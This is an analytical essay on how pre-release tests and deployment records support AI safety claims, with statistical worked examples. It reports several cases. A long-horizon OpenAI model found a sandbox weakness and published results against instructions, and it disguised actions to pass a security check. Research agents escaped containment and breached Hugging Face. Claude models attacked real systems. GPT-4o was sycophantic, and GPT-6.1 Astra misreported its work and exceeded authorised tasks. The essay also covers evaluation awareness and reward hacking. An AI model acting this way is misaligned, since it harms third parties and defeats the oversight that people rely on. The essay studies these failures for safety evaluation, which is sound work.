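Williams and colleagues explain the result partly by the fact that many rates hardly changed between the two models, which favours a forecast of no change. The simulation came closer than that forecast in eight of the 11 categories where the rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but in only three of the other nine. The first comparison is less impressive than it looks, because those 11 categories were selected for having changed, so a forecast of no change was certain to be wrong by at least that factor in each of them. Nobody knows before release which categories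 will change that much.

The largest error was for calculator hacking, in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as though it had run a search. The simulation implied that the rate of this behavior would fall by about 85%, but it more than tripled, to 21 times the forecast rate. The authors acknowledge that errors this large limit how far anyone can rely on the method in its current form.

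The main evidence that the audit can find new problems also comes from calculator hacking, which first appeared with GPT‑5.1. When the researchers later simulated that release, the audit found the behaviour. For GPT‑5.4, they predicted that no new kind of misalignment would occur in more than about 0.003% of ChatGPT replies, and an audit of about 700,000 real conversations found none. That conclusion assumes that the audit catches every new kind of behaviour that appears at least ten times in the sample, and one success with a fairly common behaviour is weak support for this assumption.

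### Where the errors came from

A forecast can fail because users behave differently with the new model, or because the simulation does not reproduce the conditions in which the model runs. Williams and colleagues separated the two causes by rerunning GPT‑5.4 on its own real conversations after release. Any difference between these results and its measured rates had to come from the simulated environment. They then compared the results with those from the older GPT‑5.2 conversations to measure how much the change in what users wrote mattered.

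Most of the largest errors came from the simulated environment. If the simulation had been perfect, the worst error would have been a factor of about 2.5 instead of 21. This is encouraging because engineers can improve a simulation, whereas they can't sample future conversations in advance. The authors suspect that the main cause was a difference between the software they used to generate replies and the software that serves real users, which they say they have since fixed. Only forecasts for later models will show whether the fix works.

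Tools are a more lasting difficulty because a model that edits files or searches the web depends on things that change. Letting an unreleased model act on live systems could also cause the harm that the test is meant to predict. For about 120,000 coding tasks by OpenAI employees, the researchers instead had another model simulate the tools' responses. They gave it aids such as the original conversation and a copy of the code as it stood at the time. A third model then tried to pick the real run from pairs of one real and one simulated run. It chose wrongly 11.6% of the time when the simulating model had no aids and 49.5% of the time when it had them, which is close to guessing. The researchers used this method to forecast that GPT‑5.5 would misbehave more than GPT‑5.4 in most categories, but they did not compare the forecast with GPT‑5.5's real use.

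Rates also changed while a model was in use, and for the typical category they varied more during that time than from one model to the next. OpenAI's changes to the models' standing instructions may explain some of this. The researchers measured GPT‑5.4 over two weeks, starting a week after its release, so a forecast that was accurate for those two weeks might not have been accurate for the following months.

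### Whether the model can tell that it is in a test

Another advantage of realistic conversations is that a model may be less likely to recognise the test. When asked, GPT‑5.2 classified 5.4% of real conversations, 5.1% of simulated ones and at least 98.9% of the conventional tests in the comparison as evaluations. The researchers also found "metagaming", or reasoning about oversight, in the model's written thoughts in 0.12% of real conversations, 0.08% of simulated ones and 62% of tests designed to reveal scheming.

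This comparison was somewhat easier than a real forecast. It used GPT‑5.2 to continue GPT‑5.2's own conversations, whereas before a release the earlier replies come from the previous model, and a new model might detect that it had not written them. GPT‑5.2 is also an old model. The blogger thezvi, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quotes OpenAI's report that GPT‑6.2 Astra shows more signs of evaluation awareness than GPT‑6 Astra. The low rates for simulated conversations may not hold for models that are better at detecting tests.

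### How independent the check was

Williams and colleagues registered forecasts and scoring rules on 6 March 2026, before GPT‑5.4's release. After the release they made the simulation more realistic, and on 20 April they registered the new forecasts shown in the table. Nobody on the team looked at the results until the next day, so they could not have adjusted the forecasts to fit. But the new forecasts came too late to inform the decision to release GPT‑5.4. OpenAI's public summary calls the GPT‑5.4 forecasts "pre-registered" without mentioning the update.

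The forecasts fixed before release did not clearly beat an assumption of no change (p = 0.64) or the older tests (p = 0.13). The April forecasts clearly beat the older tests (p = 0.006), but the team then found two mistakes in the data for the comparison methods, both of which had favoured the simulation. After correction, the result against the older tests was p = 0.047, which the team says should not count as confirmation because it had already seen the outcomes. To its credit, the team published all three sets of results, so readers can see how much the conclusion depends on which set they use.

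OpenAI wrote the forecasts, chose the categories, supplied the graders and measured the outcomes. Using the same graders before and after release makes the two rates comparable, but it can hide the graders' mistakes. If a grader misses half of all fabricated facts, both rates will be half what they should be, and the forecast can still look accurate. A grader that misses the same share for every model would still show whether the rate had risen or fallen. But if a new model hides its intentions better than the old one, the grader may report a fall in deception both before and after release when deception has actually increased. For misaligned behaviour, the graders read the model's written reasoning, which may not always reveal what the model is doing.

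Outsiders can partly repeat the exercise with WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024. The researchers used 100,000 of these conversations in place of OpenAI's private data. Their average error was 2.44, compared with 1.75 using recent private data, and they correctly predicted which of two models would do better 64% of the time. An outside auditor could therefore make forecasts without OpenAI's help, but would still need the company's data to check them.

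Both the forecast and the check in the main study excluded business accounts, access through OpenAI's programming interface, temporary chats, conversations with attached files, and users who do not allow OpenAI to train on their data. People planning serious misuse have reasons to choose some of these options, so the measured rates may provide little evidence about their behavior.

### Forecasting rarer failures

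OpenAI does not expect the method to measure behaviour that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages. A failure that happens once in 10 million conversations has about a 10% chance of appearing at least once in a sample of a million conversations. The authors suggest deliberately sampling more of the conversations likely to cause trouble, then correcting the estimate for the oversampling.

In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong, Mu and colleagues (2025) try to predict rare behaviours from a small set of test queries. For each query, they estimate the probability that the model will respond with the unwanted behaviour. This probability may be tiny for nearly every query but much higher for a few. The highest probability tends to rise in a regular way as the number of queries grows, so the researchers fit a curve to the highest values in the small set and use it to predict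 the highest value in a much larger one. Their forecasts covered up to a thousand times as many queries as they had tested, for behaviours such as giving instructions for making dangerous chemicals.

This approach lets a developer estimate a risk before seeing any example of the failure, but it assumes that the pattern among the riskiest test queries continues among queries far riskier than any in the test. Jones and colleagues checked their forecasts against larger sets of queries, not against a released model's traffic, so they tested the extrapolation but not whether the queries represented real use. Deployment simulation is stronger on representing real use but weaker on extrapolation. Neither method can predict kinds of requests that people will make only once a model is capable enough to fulfil them.

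### Other developers and later models

Anthropic has concentrated on making tests more realistic. Its recent tests include scenarios based on real internal transcripts, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable*. But in its assessment of four cybersecurity incidents involving its models, Anthropic says that building tests that give a representative picture of behaviour in deployment is an open research problem.

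On 13 November 2026, Anthropic published recommendations for better safety evaluations. Ryan's *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading* quotes its warning that "a safety claim is only as sound as the eval behind it". Anthropic advises developers to define what they want to measure before testing, check AI graders against human experts and report statistical uncertainty. As Ryan and Business Standard describe them, the recommendations don't cover forecasting failure rates before release and checking the forecasts afterwards.

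Two of Anthropic's recommendations apply to deployment simulation. Anthropic warns that an AI grader may accept a reply because it includes a caution, even if the reply also contains harmful information. If the same grader is used for the forecast and the later check, that mistake would affect both. Anthropic also recommends simulating whole conversations, because people often extract harmful information gradually. In one example described by Business Standard, a user presents a romance scam, step by step, as an attempt to help a widowed relative find a partner. OpenAI simulates only the next reply, because simulating longer exchanges did not noticeably improve its estimates in early experiments. That may be reasonable for estimating average rates, but it could miss a user who adapts to the new model's replies.

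OpenAI used the method again in its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which forecasts misaligned behaviour by simulating the company's internal coding work. Measuring the same behaviour in Astra's real internal work would test that forecast, but not OpenAI's claim about Astra's safeguards, which concerns misuse.

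## Failures that tests missed and use revealed

A developer can forecast how often a kind of failure will occur only after a person or an automated audit has identified it. In three episodes at OpenAI between April 2025 and July 2026, models misbehaved in ways that the company's tests did not measure or were unlikely to trigger. How much such a failure counts against a safety claim depends on what the claim was.

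### What one failure can refute

A single forbidden action disproves the claim that a model never takes such actions, but no amount of good behaviour can prove it, because the model might still take one on the next task. This asymmetry doesn't apply to claims about how often a model takes forbidden actions, where the number of failures matters.

Take a claimed rate of one failure per million uses, and a record of five failures in two million uses. The claim predicts two failures on average. If the uses are independent, the number of failures follows a Poisson distribution, in which the chance of exactly k failures is 2^k × e^(−2) / k!. The chance of five or more is then

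1 − e^(−2) × (1 + 2 + 2 + 4/3 + 2/3) = 1 − 7e^(−2) ≈ 0.053

Even if the claim were correct, there would therefore be about a 5% chance of a record at least this bad. Someone who checked 20 correct claims, each against two million uses, would expect about one record at least this bad.

A rate of 2.5 per million fits the record best, and the record is 4.9 times as likely under that rate as under the claimed one. An observer who gave the claim a probability of 0.7, and considered 2.5 per million the only alternative, would lower her probability to 0.32. She would lower it less if she also took other rates seriously, because they fit the record less well. Nine failures would be much stronger evidence against the claim, because if it were correct, only about one such record in 4,000 would contain nine or more.

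The calculation overstates the evidence against the claim if the uses were not independent, for example if all five failures came from a single jailbreak that spread among users.

When a system does something its developer said it would never do, the developer can narrow the claim to "never in ordinary use" or "never with the safeguards on". The narrower claim may well be true, but the developer chose its limits after seeing the failure, so its consistency with the record so far is weak evidence for it.

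### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT‑4o, a model available through ChatGPT, which about 500 million people were using each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The update made the model sycophantic, or too eager to please. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that, besides flattering users, the model validated their doubts, fuelled their anger, urged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions.

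Before the release, the model had generally done well in automated tests of its behaviour, and the small number of users who tried it in an A/B test seemed to like it. Some of OpenAI's expert testers reported that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, although none explicitly named sycophancy and some were more concerned about a change in tone and style. Despite these concerns, OpenAI released the update because users had responded well, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

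None of OpenAI's release tests specifically tracked sycophancy. A sycophantic update could pass them about as easily as any other, so passing was almost no evidence that the update was not sycophantic. The A/B test may have been misleading. People often like to hear that they are right, so they are, if anything, more likely to approve of a sycophantic update. If so, the good result should have made OpenAI slightly more suspicious of sycophancy. A larger trial would not have solved this problem. The behaviour was common enough for OpenAI to recognise it within days of release, so it was presumably present in the trial too, but OpenAI could not tell flattery from help using ratings and usage figures.

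The programmer and blogger Willison (2025) thinks OpenAI's biggest mistake was to trust the automated tests and the A/B test over the expert testers. With hindsight, the testers had the best evidence. It is harder to say how much weight their doubts deserved at the time, because OpenAI doesn't report how often testers have similar doubts about updates that turn out well. If testers have such doubts about most updates, their doubts about this one were weak evidence. OpenAI has since promised to block releases because of such doubts even when A/B tests look good, and to test for sycophancy directly.

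By Sunday 27 April, after two days of monitoring, OpenAI had concluded that the model was not behaving as it should. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about 24 hours. The company could react quickly because the failure was frequent and showed up in ordinary conversations. A rare failure, or one that users did not notice, could have lasted much longer.

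### OpenAI's long-horizon model

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes failures that the company's tests missed and that appeared when a model worked on one task for a long time. OpenAI had given limited internal access to the model, which was built to work by itself for very long periods and had recently disproved a well-known mathematical conjecture. The model tended to look for ways around the restrictions that OpenAI had placed on it.

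In one case, OpenAI told the model to post its results only on the company's internal chat, but the instructions for the public benchmark it was working on were to publish them. The model followed the benchmark's instructions. It spent an hour finding a weakness in its sandbox, the isolated environment that should have kept it off the internet, and then published the results. In another case, a security check blocked the model. The model disguised its actions to get past the check, and told the user it was doing so.

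Earlier models had given up when they met such barriers, so their lack of escapes was evidence of limited persistence more than of a strong sandbox. The sandbox presumably had similar weaknesses all along. A test that ended after half an hour would also have missed the new model's escape. For a model like this, exposure depends on both the number of tasks and how long each one lasts.

OpenAI paused access and turned the failures into new tests. It trained the model to remember its instructions during long tasks and added a monitor that examines the whole task, because a series of steps can lead to something unacceptable even if each step looks harmless. OpenAI then replayed a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be low-severity. This is reasonable evidence that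 the safeguards dealt with the known problems, but much weaker evidence about other problems, since OpenAI had designed them with these failures in mind.

On 20 July 2026, OpenAI reported that it had not observed "any serious circumvention of safeguards" since it began restoring access several weeks earlier. How strongly this suggests that the repair worked depends on how much employees used the model in those weeks. OpenAI doesn't give a figure, and a few weeks of limited use could involve 300 tasks or 3,000. Suppose that the unrepaired model seriously circumvented its safeguards in one task out of every 1,000. Over 300 tasks, it would have had a 74% chance of a clean record, so a clean record would be only 1.35 times as likely with a perfect repair as with no repair. Over 3,000 tasks, that chance would be 5%, and a clean record would be 20 times as likely with a perfect repair.

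OpenAI could report only the cases it "observed", and it decided which of them were "serious". In one case it classed as low-severity, the model tried, without a good reason, to connect to other employees' computing resources. The report provides some evidence that the model no longer gets around its safeguards frequently and conspicuously, but little evidence about rare failures.

It also covers only one model with its new safeguards. During roughly the same weeks, other OpenAI models ran without those safeguards in a test of their hacking abilities, and some broke into another company's systems.

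### The Hugging Face incident

OpenAI was testing how well its models could carry out cyberattacks. It reduced their safeguards to measure their full abilities and relied on a sandbox to contain them. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the main cause of the incident was a research model that the company never intended to release. Copies of this model, which should have been working separately, found ways to exchange messages. They used previously unknown software flaws to reach the internet and searched other companies' services for the answers to the test. From 11 July, they broke into Hugging Face's servers and obtained a limited amount of private data.

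OpenAI had tested the sandbox beforehand, but the incident showed that models could get out of it, even though the main model involved had not been released. Developers can therefore get evidence about containment before release, while they still have time to act on it. After the incident, OpenAI delayed some training runs and extended its monitoring to more of its tests.

Obtaining this evidence also harmed outsiders. In Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI’s escaping models show why*, the former OpenAI researcher Steven Adler compares the incident to a new aeroplane that crashes during a test flight and hits people who weren't on board. A developer needs good evidence about containment before testing dangerous abilities, because using the test to get that evidence can harm others.

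The incident is weaker evidence about how a released model would behave. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had solved before the incident. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed on their improvised message board. Ordinary users rarely give a model an apparently impossible hacking task with its safeguards reduced. When OpenAI later tested how readily a model would compromise infrastructure during such tasks, running it with ChatGPT's standing instructions and surrounding software could reduce the tendency more than a hundredfold. If that result carries over to real use, the released product is much safer than the incident suggests, but its safety depends heavily on those instructions and that software.

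As with GPT‑4o, people inside the company had seen signs of the problem. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed or failed to act on several of them. In late May, an internal team noticed agents using a message board and reaching the internet. When the agents' activity caused an outage in early July, the leaders who dealt with it did not know how significant the activity was. They had the affected software rebuilt, and the tests resumed.

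### Which assumption was wrong?

A prediction that a model will not break into other companies' systems depends on assumptions about the model's dispositions, the safeguards, the configuration of the computers and the tasks people will set. A break-in shows that at least one of these assumptions was wrong, but it doesn't show which. The French physicist Pierre Duhem described this problem in 1906. He argued that an experiment that contradicts a prediction counts against the whole group of hypotheses behind it, and that physicists cannot work out by logic alone which one to give up.

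One failure can refute a claim about what a whole system never does, but it may not refute a claim about one of its parts. For example, OpenAI first said that GPT‑4o had become sycophantic because the company had focused too much on short-term feedback from users. A few days later, it suggested that several changes had caused the sycophancy in combination, although each had looked beneficial by itself. The rollback reversed all the changes at once, so it could confirm that the update was to blame but not show how much each change had contributed.

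Probabilities can help to divide the blame. Suppose a model will leave a real company alone if it is unwilling to attack real companies and can also tell that this company is real. If either condition fails, it will attack. An observer gives the model a 90% chance of being unwilling and, independently, a 60% chance of being able to tell. The chance of an attack is then 1 − 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.46. If an attack occurs, the probability that the model was unwilling to attack real companies becomes

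0.9 × 0.4 / 0.46 ≈ 0.78

The probability that it could tell the company was real falls much further, from 0.6 to 0.13, so she will mostly blame the confusing situation. Another observer who started with the two probabilities reversed would mostly blame the model's dispositions. Both would be reasoning correctly from the same event, and to settle their disagreement they would need evidence about one condition alone.

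### Faulty models or faulty tests

People disagreed in much the same way about the incidents of 2026. O'Brien (2026), in the opinion article *Have we crossed the AI Rubicon?*, attributes the breakouts to flawed evaluations rather than rogue models. Anthropic at first explained its own incidents similarly. After OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs and found six in which its Claude models had broken into real organisations' systems. The instructions for these hacking exercises said the models had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left it open. In *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on 30 July, Anthropic therefore called the incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. It argued that the models had mistaken real systems for simulated ones, and that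 this was arguably reasonable.

One of the models, Claude Mythos 5, had published harmful software that 15 real systems then ran. Early in the run, it had reasoned that this would be a real attack if it was on the real internet, but it then persuaded itself that it was in a simulation. In a letter to Anthropic, the office of US Rep. Casar called it troubling that a model could reason itself out of a correct conclusion. By 31 August, Anthropic had partly changed its mind. Its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) blamed poor operational security, but also the models' motivated reasoning and their willingness to do harm to complete a narrow task.

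To distinguish between these explanations, Anthropic then returned to particular points in the recorded runs, changed the information the model had and let it continue. If Mythos 5 had attacked only because it honestly believed it was in a simulation, clearer signs that the systems were real should have stopped it. These signs made the model more likely to acknowledge possible harm, but they did not meaningfully change what it did. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic also showed separate copies of Mythos 5 the outputs from the incident, one at a time and without the earlier context. These copies were much more likely to recognise signs of a real system than the model had been during the incident.

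Anthropic withdrew its original diagnosis because of these results. It admitted that it should not have based such strong claims about the models' beliefs on the models' own statements about them.

The same method gave different results for the other two models. Claude Opus 4.7 had recognised its target was a real company but had assumed the company was part of the exercise. When Anthropic added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, the model went ahead significantly less often, so the lack of clear limits in its instructions probably explains much of its behaviour. An internal research model had stopped its attack once it realised its target was real, and in July Anthropic had described this as grounds for cautious optimism. But when Anthropic reran the model from points in that run, the model usually continued the attack, so its decision to stop may have been luck.

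Anthropic believes that none of the incidents would have happened without the configuration mistake, which left the tests improperly isolated. That mistake explains how an attack could reach a real company, but not why the model carried it out. When a developer relies on several layers of protection, any one of which should prevent harm, serious harm shows that all of them failed, including the model itself.

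Anthropic's audits before release had given no warning of misbehaviour this severe. The company had never tried a hacking exercise that had no permitted solution and mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality. It has since built one. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in it about 80% of the time, compared with roughly 30% for the newer Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. The newer models did so only after stating, correctly, that the environment was simulated. They are more restrained than Mythos 5 in these conditions, but the exercise can't establish how often they would attack a real target. Anthropic considers such behaviour unlikely in ordinary use, where people aren't asking the model to carry out a cyberattack. That is plausible, but the hacking exercises provide little evidence for it.

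It is harder to attribute the attack on Hugging Face to confused agents. In some of the written reasoning that OpenAI published in August, agents acknowledged that the target was an outside company and that the attack was arguably unauthorised, although Fortune (2026) had reported in July that the AI did not know it was hacking and was just completing a task. Some agents hesitated and then carried on, while others refused to take part. OpenAI blames a combination of the models' misbehaviour, the missing safeguards and the unknown software flaws. Its account of how the behaviour began is hard for outsiders to check. Fortune (2026) reported in August that OpenAI had asked the two outside investigators, METR and Redwood Research, to examine only the events of 7 to 13 July, although the agents had left their first message in May.

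Even when a model is clearly at fault, its developer still needs to know why it misbehaved. Anthropic tested one possible cause by training a model on 80 sets of tasks that could reward cheating. In simulations, this model broke out of its sandbox and attacked other organisations' systems, and it misbehaved more severely than it had before the extra training. Rewarding cheating can therefore produce this kind of behaviour, but that doesn't show it did so in Mythos 5. Anthropic found no single cause of that model's biased reasoning, and such reasoning had not become more common during training. The Decoder reports that METR wants investigators to be able to remove particular parts of the training data and see whether the behaviour changes, which would test the suspected cause in the model that failed.

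## How the decision to release selects the evidence

Deployment records cover only the systems that looked safe enough beforehand, because people can learn how a system behaves in use only if someone has decided to use it. When a developer wrongly approves a system, its failures can reveal the mistake if people notice and record them, but nothing later reveals the mistake of holding back a system that would have done no harm.

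### The selective labels problem

Decisions about bail create the same gap. A judge can release a defendant until the trial or keep him in jail, and we find out whether he would have come back to court only if she releases him. *The Selective Labels Problem* (Lakkaraju et al., 2017) examines how to tell whether a computer model predicts better than judges in this situation. Outcomes are called labels in machine learning, and here the judges' decisions determine which cases have them. Judges release people who seem likely to return, sometimes for reasons missing from the data, such as how a defendant behaves in court, so a model that predicts well for released defendants could predict badly for the rest.

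Their method, contraction, relies on the fact that some judges are more lenient than others. Suppose a court assigns cases at random, and a lenient judge releases 90 of every 100 defendants while a strict judge releases 70. The researchers take the lenient judge's 90 and remove the 20 the model rates as riskiest. They count how many of the remaining 70 missed their court date and compare this with the number among the strict judge's 70. They don't have to guess what any jailed defendant would have done, because a judge released everyone they count.

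Contraction cannot help with defendants whom every judge would jail. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) proposes filling in missing outcomes where experts consistently agree, on the assumption that their agreement indicates they are right. This method may improve a model's predictions, but it cannot reveal a mistake that all the experts share.

The problem is worse for AI releases because usually only one developer decides whether to release a given model. Other companies may be more lenient, but they decide about different models. If one country allowed a model that another blocked, the first country's record would give some idea of what the second had avoided or missed, although their users and laws would also differ. D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, describes a similar difficulty in fields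 such as criminal justice and healthcare. High stakes make careful evaluation of an AI system essential, but they are also why people have so far trusted only humans with the decisions, so the available data come from human choices.

### The hot stove effect

A cat that has sat on a hot stove will avoid cold stoves too, and so never learns that they are harmless. Denrell and March (2001), in *Adaptation as Information Restriction*, used this idea to explain why people and organisations often seem averse to risk and change, which is usually attributed to a dislike of risk. They explored the possibility that it arises because learners repeat what went well and avoid what went badly. Further experience corrects a first impression that was too favourable, but a learner who has given up never gets the experience that would correct one that was too unfavourable.

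Suppose 100 developers each try a new kind of AI agent that causes an accident in 20% of projects. About 20 of them have an accident in their first project and give up, with a recorded accident rate of 100%. The other 80 carry on and eventually record a rate close to 20%. The recorded rates then average about 36%, although all the developers had equally safe agents and recorded their own experience correctly.

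Denrell's *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs* extends the theory to learners who try an option less often after a bad result instead of abandoning it. If the 20 unlucky developers each ran one more project before giving up, the average would still be 28%. The developers could reduce the error by remembering that one or two projects are a small sample and by considering other developers' results.

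Selective labels and the hot stove effect can bias estimates of danger in opposite directions. Someone who studies only released systems will probably underestimate how dangerous AI systems in general are, since developers held back some that tested badly. A developer who abandons a design after one bad result may overestimate its danger. When the possible harm is severe, accepting this second error may be right, because another trial could do far more harm than losing a good design.

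### GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra, the successor to GPT-6 Astra, in October 2026 but shelved it in late September. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that the model was more deceptive than its predecessor in internal tests. It sometimes failed to disclose accurately what it had done, and it tended to go beyond its authorised tasks without asking. *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* (Digital Trends) adds that the model sometimes used outside tools or services even when this could be unsafe. The model was also less likely to stop before finishing a task, and OpenAI's head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, said it was difficult to make a model persistent while keeping it within its limits.

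OpenAI's decision to halt the rollout implies that it expected the model to overstep its limits or mislead users too often. There will be no public outcome to check that forecast against. The decision may have prevented serious harm, or ChatGPT's standing instructions and monitoring might have been enough to prevent it. In Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out*, Andrea Baronchelli, a professor of complexity science, supports the decision but notes that the published information doesn't show how likely the model was to cause harm. He compares the model to a car whose maker knows that the brakes sometimes fail. On this view, a known defect can justify holding a product back even if nobody can say how many accidents it would have caused.

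Other events do little to test the forecast. On 20 September, an OpenAI agent that was supposed to be offline during training reached a public chatbot, but OpenAI said this was a different model from GPT-6.1, according to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November. If GPT-6.2 gets through a year without serious trouble, this could be because OpenAI fixed the problems or because GPT-6.1 would not have caused serious trouble either.

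GPT-6.2 also has a weakness that resembles one of the reasons for shelving GPT-6.1. thezvi quotes OpenAI's finding that GPT-6.2 was more likely than GPT-6 Astra to leave out known obstacles when reporting on its work. Without comparable figures for GPT-6.1, outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI reduced the problem or decided to accept it.

### Choosing the best of several versions

The release decision can also make a system look worse in use than in tests, even if neither the system nor the tasks have changed. Suppose a developer has ten versions of a model, each of which fails on 1% of tasks, and tests each version on 1,000 tasks. On average a version will fail ten times, but the best of the ten will typically fail only about five times. Each version has a 7% chance of failing five times or fewer, so there is roughly an even chance that at least one of the ten will. If the developer releases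 a version that failed five times and forecasts a failure rate of 0.5%, the rate in use will be twice the forecast.

Choosing the version with the best test result is still sensible, because the versions may really differ. Suppose five of them fail on 0.5% of tasks and the other five on 1.5%. The chosen version will almost certainly be one of the better five, so users will be safer. But it will have failed only two or three times in the test, a rate of about 0.26%, so its failure rate in use will again be about twice its test rate.

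The developer can avoid this error by testing the chosen version again on new tasks and basing the forecast only on the second result. The error returns if the developer keeps retesting until a version passes. The blogger nostalgebraist criticised Anthropic for running the same evaluations on many snapshots of Claude 4, a practice that carries this risk even without any training aimed at the tests.

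It therefore helps to know when a developer built each test. On 9 September 2026, OpenAI updated the GPT-6 Astra system card to clarify which alignment tests it had built after training. A test built after training cannot have influenced which version looked best during training, but a developer could still use it to choose among finished versions.

### Pausing after a failure

If a developer stops using a system as soon as it fails, the record will contain exactly one failure, at the end. Averaging the failure rates from many such records gives a misleading result. Suppose each system fails on 1% of uses, and let N be the number of uses up to and including the first failure. The recorded rate is 1/N, and its average is

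p × ln(1/p) / (1 − p) = 0.01 × 4.605 / 0.99 ≈ 0.047

or nearly five times the true rate. The average is so high because a few systems fail almost immediately and have recorded rates of 100% or 50%. Adding the records together before dividing avoids the problem. A hundred such systems would have 100 failures in about 10,000 uses, which gives the correct rate of 1%.

This stopping rule makes no difference to a Bayesian assessing a single system. If the failure rate is p, the probability of N − 1 successes followed by a failure is p(1 − p)^(N−1). If the developer had planned N uses in advance and seen one failure, the probability would be N times as large, because the failure could have come at any point. The factor N doesn't depend on p, so it cancels when the assessor compares possible failure rates. Mayo's objection that a stopping rule can make a favourable result likely has less force here,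 since the record always ends with a failure.

Choosing when to start a count of failures can be more misleading. A count that starts just after the latest failure contains no failures by definition. If a system fails on 1% of uses and nobody repairs it, its developer can typically report about 100 uses since the last failure. Starting a new count makes sense if the developer has changed the system, but the new count applies only to the changed system.

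OpenAI paused some of its training for two weeks after the Hugging Face incident, then continued smaller-scale work under stricter controls. It later paused training of its most capable systems again and, as Bloomberg reports, resumed only after cutting off their internet access. If no model escapes from now on, that will be evidence that the new arrangements work, but much weaker evidence that the models would leave other companies alone with internet access.

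### Restricting who can use a system

Giving access only to low-risk users can also make the record understate how often the system would cause harm if it were public. Suppose one in every 100 public sessions would come from someone attempting misuse, and one in 100 of those sessions would lead to harm, compared with one in 100,000 ordinary sessions. The developer would see about one harmful session in 100,000 if it admitted only trusted users, but about 11 in 100,000 if it released the system to the public.

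The lower figure is correct for trusted users and misleading only when applied to the public. If the developer had admitted a random sample of the public, the expected rate would be correct for the public, although a small sample would leave more uncertainty. When a sample includes too few people from one group, statisticians can often correct for this by giving those people more weight, but they can't do so if the sample includes nobody from that group.

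Developers have good reasons not to choose early users at random. OpenAI first released GPT-5.6 to a small group of trusted partners at the US government's request, according to its *GPT-5.6 Preview System Card* (2026). OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* describes a release that began with a limited set of organisations and was to reach paying subscribers over the following days. Trouble-free use by those organisations in the first days would have been weak evidence about the safety of the wider release.

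Restrictions on what a model will do also limit what its deployment can show about safety. Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó GPT-6.2 y limitó su ayuda en ciberseguridad* (2026) reports that OpenAI tightened the default limits on higher-risk cybersecurity requests for GPT-6.2. OpenAI acknowledges that this makes the model less useful than GPT-6 Astra even for permitted cybersecurity work. A low rate of misuse would be evidence that the model is safe with these limits, but not that OpenAI could safely relax them.

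### What outsiders can infer from a release

Outsiders have not seen all the developer's test results. How much they can learn about a system's safety from its release depends on how often the developer would release a safe system and how often it would release an unsafe one.

Suppose an outsider thinks a system has a 0.7 probability of being safe. If the developer would release 90% of safe systems and 60% of unsafe ones, the Bayes factor of a release is 0.9/0.6, or 1.5. If it would still release 90% of safe systems but only 10% of unsafe ones, the factor is 9. The table also includes a developer under strong pressure to release, and shows how each decision would change the outsider's probability.

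| Developer | Safe systems released | Unsafe systems released | Bayes factor of a release | Probability of safety after a release | Probability of safety after a refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 90% | 10% | 9 | 0.95 | 0.21 |
| Lenient | 90% | 60% | 1.5 | 0.78 | 0.37 |
| Under strong pressure | 99% | 80% | 1.2 | 0.74 | 0.10 |

The outsider should not count the same evidence twice. If she has already read the developer's published test results, the release should affect her confidence only as far as it is evidence about results she hasn't seen. If the developer had published everything it knew, the release would add almost nothing.

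A developer can also hold back a system only for dangers it knows about or suspects. Tests can reveal that a model often exceeds its authority, so for frequent misbehaviour a careful developer might come close to the strict case. If the danger is a rare failure that no test is likely to trigger, safe and unsafe systems will look alike to the developer, so it will release both about equally often. The Bayes factor will then be close to 1, however careful the developer is. The same is true if an unsafe model behaves well because it recognises the tests.

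A developer's refusal to release one system can make its next release slightly more informative. If the outsider thinks the developer is equally likely to be strict or lenient, as the table defines them, a release has a factor of 2.6. If the developer first refuses to release one system, the probability that it is strict rises from 50% to 64%, and a later release of an unrelated system has a factor of 3.2. OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra is some reason to treat its later releases as stronger evidence of safety. This applies less to GPT-6.2, because that model's own reporting problem makes it less clear how strict OpenAI's standard was.

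### Pressures and commitments

OpenAI has had strong commercial reasons to release its models. TNW's *OpenAI says it has overtaken Anthropic* notes that the Financial Times presented GPT-6 Astra as arriving ahead of a planned stock-market listing. Bloomberg reports that by November OpenAI had postponed the listing until the following year and was raising money at a valuation of $1.25 trillion. It released GPT-6.2 a few days before Anthropic's listing. Such pressure makes a release weaker evidence of safety. It can also make a decision not to release a model stronger evidence of danger, because a company rarely gives up a valuable product without a reason. OpenAI's refusal to release GPT-6.1 Astra, announced just before its annual developer conference, suggests that the test results were poor. But a model that misreports its work is also a worse product, so safety may not have been the only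 reason.

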